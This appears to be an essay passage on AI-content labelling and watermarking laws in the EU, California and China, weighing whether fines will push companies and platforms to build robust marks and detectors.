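Independent experts drew up a code of practice that contains the details (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The code is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). But the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for proving compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026), so many companies will probably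 follow it anyway. Breaking Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the website ComplianceHub.

The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels for deepfakes among the ways that very large platforms can reduce risks to the public. It also gives users a right to complain when a platform hides their content or stops paying them. A musician could use that right if a platform gave her song an AI label and also made it less visible. If the platform only added the label, she might have no right to complain. A distributor like TuneCore may not count as a platform under the Act.

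#### California

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and has changed it twice, most recently on 30 September 2026. The first version applied only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. One of the new laws, SB 1000, removed this threshold immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The rules now cover any publicly available generator, but they don't cover text. The chairs of a group that worked on the EU code nevertheless called the European rules "aligned" with California's, in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*.

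SB 1000, as published by the news site CalMatters (2026), requires an AI company to put a hidden disclosure in each image, video or recording. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or only altered the content. Where technically feasible, it must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The company must offer a free public tool for reading the disclosure, but may limit access to prevent malicious use. That could help it stop attackers from testing their edits against the tool.

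The legislature also tried to reduce misleading labels. Cropping, resizing, changing colours and removing background noise count as minor modifications and need no disclosure. Using AI to fill in a patch of sky above a flooded street isn't on the list, so the photograph would have to carry a mark. The companion law, AB 2713, also published by CalMatters (2026), requires platforms to show when provenance data identifies content as generated or "substantially altered". Platforms will have to decide whether edits like the added sky meet that standard.

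From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data and show it to users, and must not knowingly remove it. They can ignore data that doesn't follow a widely adopted standard. AB 2713 doesn't require platforms to run an AI-content detector on files that arrive without provenance data. The law covers social media, file sharing, mass messaging and search engines. Music streaming services don't clearly fit any of these categories, although AI uploads are already a financial problem in music.

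California has gone further than the EU in dealing with downloadable models. An amendment in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) will forbid websites from knowingly offering models that don't add disclosures, also from January 2027. This should make unmarked models harder to find, but users can usually delete the marking code from a model they have downloaded. A developer that knows an identifiable licensee has done this must end the licence or order the licensee to comply, but it has no duty to look for such licensees.

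Earlier drafts of AB 853 would also have banned software made mainly to remove the hidden disclosures, but the final law doesn't include that ban. American copyright law, by contrast, forbids people from removing ownership information from a work if they know it will help infringement.

#### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The Measures require AI services to put a hidden label in each file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a content number. Services whose output could mislead people must also add a label that users can see or hear. A customer can ask for a copy without that second label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a log for at least six months.

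Platforms must then sort uploads into three groups. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-made, the platform tells viewers so. If there is no metadata but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform says the content may be AI-made. If the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI content. The third group goes beyond California's rules, because an uploader can't avoid the label just by deleting the metadata.

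The Chinese measures also ban people from maliciously deleting, changing, hiding or forging labels, from supplying tools for doing so, and from using improper labels to harm others. But to enforce these bans, the authorities have to identify the person responsible, and metadata is easy to delete without leaving a clue about who did it.

### Who gains when a platform adds a label?

Suppose a video earns $2,000 in advertising revenue. If the copyright owner makes a valid claim, the uploader's share goes to the owner and YouTube keeps its own. Now suppose the video is AI-made and a label persuades 5% of viewers (a figure invented for this example) to leave. The video then earns $1,900, and nobody receives the missing $100. YouTube can keep its share after a copyright claim without losing viewers, but a label that works by warning people may well drive some of them away.

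AI labels also lack claimants. Record companies know which songs they own, search for copies and complain when YouTube misses them. *SB 1000* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation among the harms behind the law. A victim of deepfake pornography has an urgent reason to complain, but she wants the video removed, not labelled. Someone who believes a fake political video may never find out that it is fake, and so may never complain.

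Missed cases also do more harm to a labelling system than to Content ID, because viewers who see labels on most AI videos may start to trust videos without one.

Music streaming is the clearest exception, because fake plays of AI songs take money from identifiable people. Most services divide a fixed share of their revenue among songs in proportion to their plays. If 2% of plays were of AI songs and 85% of those plays were fake, which is within the range Deezer has reported, fraudsters would take $1.7 million of every $100 million in royalties.

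The service doesn't necessarily pay more, since the total is fixed, but other musicians and record labels receive less. The labels are the same organised companies that pressed YouTube to build a matching system in 2006, and they can check their payments, compare services and threaten to withhold their music. Deezer's investment in detection is therefore better evidence of what platforms do when royalties are at stake than of what they will do about AI videos in general.

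Singers and actors have a similar interest when AI copies their voices or faces, and YouTube has built tools for them. Advertisers could become another exception. Adalytics found the pirated films while studying ad campaigns, and YouTube says it credits advertisers whose ads appear on such videos. If brands refused to pay for ads on undisclosed AI videos, YouTube would lose money on each video it missed.

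A platform can also give honest uploaders a reason to label their content. Meta's plan to limit the reach of unlabelled realistic AI content would do this, at least in principle, because labelled videos would then reach more viewers. The plan works only if Meta can recognise unlabelled AI videos, so it still needs a detector or a durable mark.

### The case that liability will produce investment

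People who expect AI marking to improve can cite Content ID as a precedent. Its early versions missed songs with modest changes of pitch, and YouTube didn't profit directly from recognising songs until it reached agreements with their owners. Legal pressure helped bring about those agreements, and the business grew afterwards.

The new penalties are large enough for AI companies to take seriously. The European maximum is €3 billion for a company with €100 billion in annual turnover. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that each day counts separately, so a single continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year. That is little for a leading AI company, but it could put a small one, which SB 1000 now also covers, out of business. The law doesn't clearly settle whether each unmarked image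 is a separate violation, and the total could be much higher if courts treated it as one.

The laws have already changed what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all published details of text watermarks in the months around the European deadline. None of them would have earned money directly from making customers' text traceable, so the deadline most likely explains the timing.

The European standard can also become stricter without a new law, because it refers to the state of the art. If one company develops a cheap watermark that survives changes of pitch, a competitor whose mark does not survive them would find it harder to argue that nothing better was feasible. California's wording could have the same effect. A public verification tool also lets researchers and journalists test whether each company's mark survives ordinary editing.

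This argument is strong for adding marks but weaker for making them resist deliberate removal. A large company can add a watermark centrally, at low cost, and a regulator can generate a few hundred images to check for it. Content ID improved partly because owners could find copies it had missed. But a file whose watermark has been removed usually looks like any other unmarked file, so neither the company nor the regulator knows that the mark has failed.

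### The case for cheap labels and weak marks

The opposing forecast is that companies will spend just enough to comply. The phrase "technically feasible" leaves them room to do so. A company accused of using a removable mark could also cite the proof by Zhang and colleagues that, under their assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without spoiling the content. That wouldn't excuse a mark that disappears when somebody saves a picture in another format, but a regulator would still face the difficult task of deciding how much harder removal must become before a mark is good enough.

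A code of practice can have a similar effect. It tells a company which measures will satisfy regulators, so the company doesn't have to guess. The company then has little financial reason to go beyond the code, even if its engineers know how evaders remove the mark.

Excessive labelling is a different risk, and it depends on the price of each kind of mistake. Let *M* be the cost to a platform of missing an AI file, and *F* the cost to it of labelling a human file by mistake. If *p* is the chance that a file is AI-made, the cheaper choice is to label it whenever

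*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

or *p* > *F* ÷ (*M* + *F*).

Suppose missing an AI-made song costs the platform $1 on average, counting the chance of a fine, while a false label costs it 2 cents in lost views. The platform would then save money by labelling any song with more than about a 2% chance of being AI-made. If a false label also cost $1, perhaps because musicians could claim compensation, that threshold would rise to 50%.

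The risks of labeling too much and too little differ across the three jurisdictions. Chinese platforms have the strongest reason to label too much, because they must look for traces of AI and have a "suspected" category for doubtful cases. California's platforms can wait for standard provenance data, so its law is more likely to produce too few labels, except on photographs with small AI edits. In Europe, the AI Act puts most of the pressure on generators and professional users. If platforms there start using detectors widely, it will probably be to stop fraud or satisfy advertisers.

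Both forecasts could be right about different people. The laws give large AI companies good reason to mark nearly everything they generate and to make the marks survive compression, screenshots and other careless handling, which would make labels much more common. But the laws give almost nobody a reason to pay for the harder work of catching someone who uses an unmarked model or removes the mark on purpose, unless that person is taking money from others.

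Lawmakers could change this by giving injured people the right to sue. In the same legislative session, California gave that right to children who suffer actual harm from violations of its new chatbot law. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the state left enforcement of the session's other AI and privacy bills to public authorities. A musician whose song carries a false AI label, or a singer whose imitator went undetected because an AI company used a weak mark, will have to persuade one of those authorities to pursue the case.
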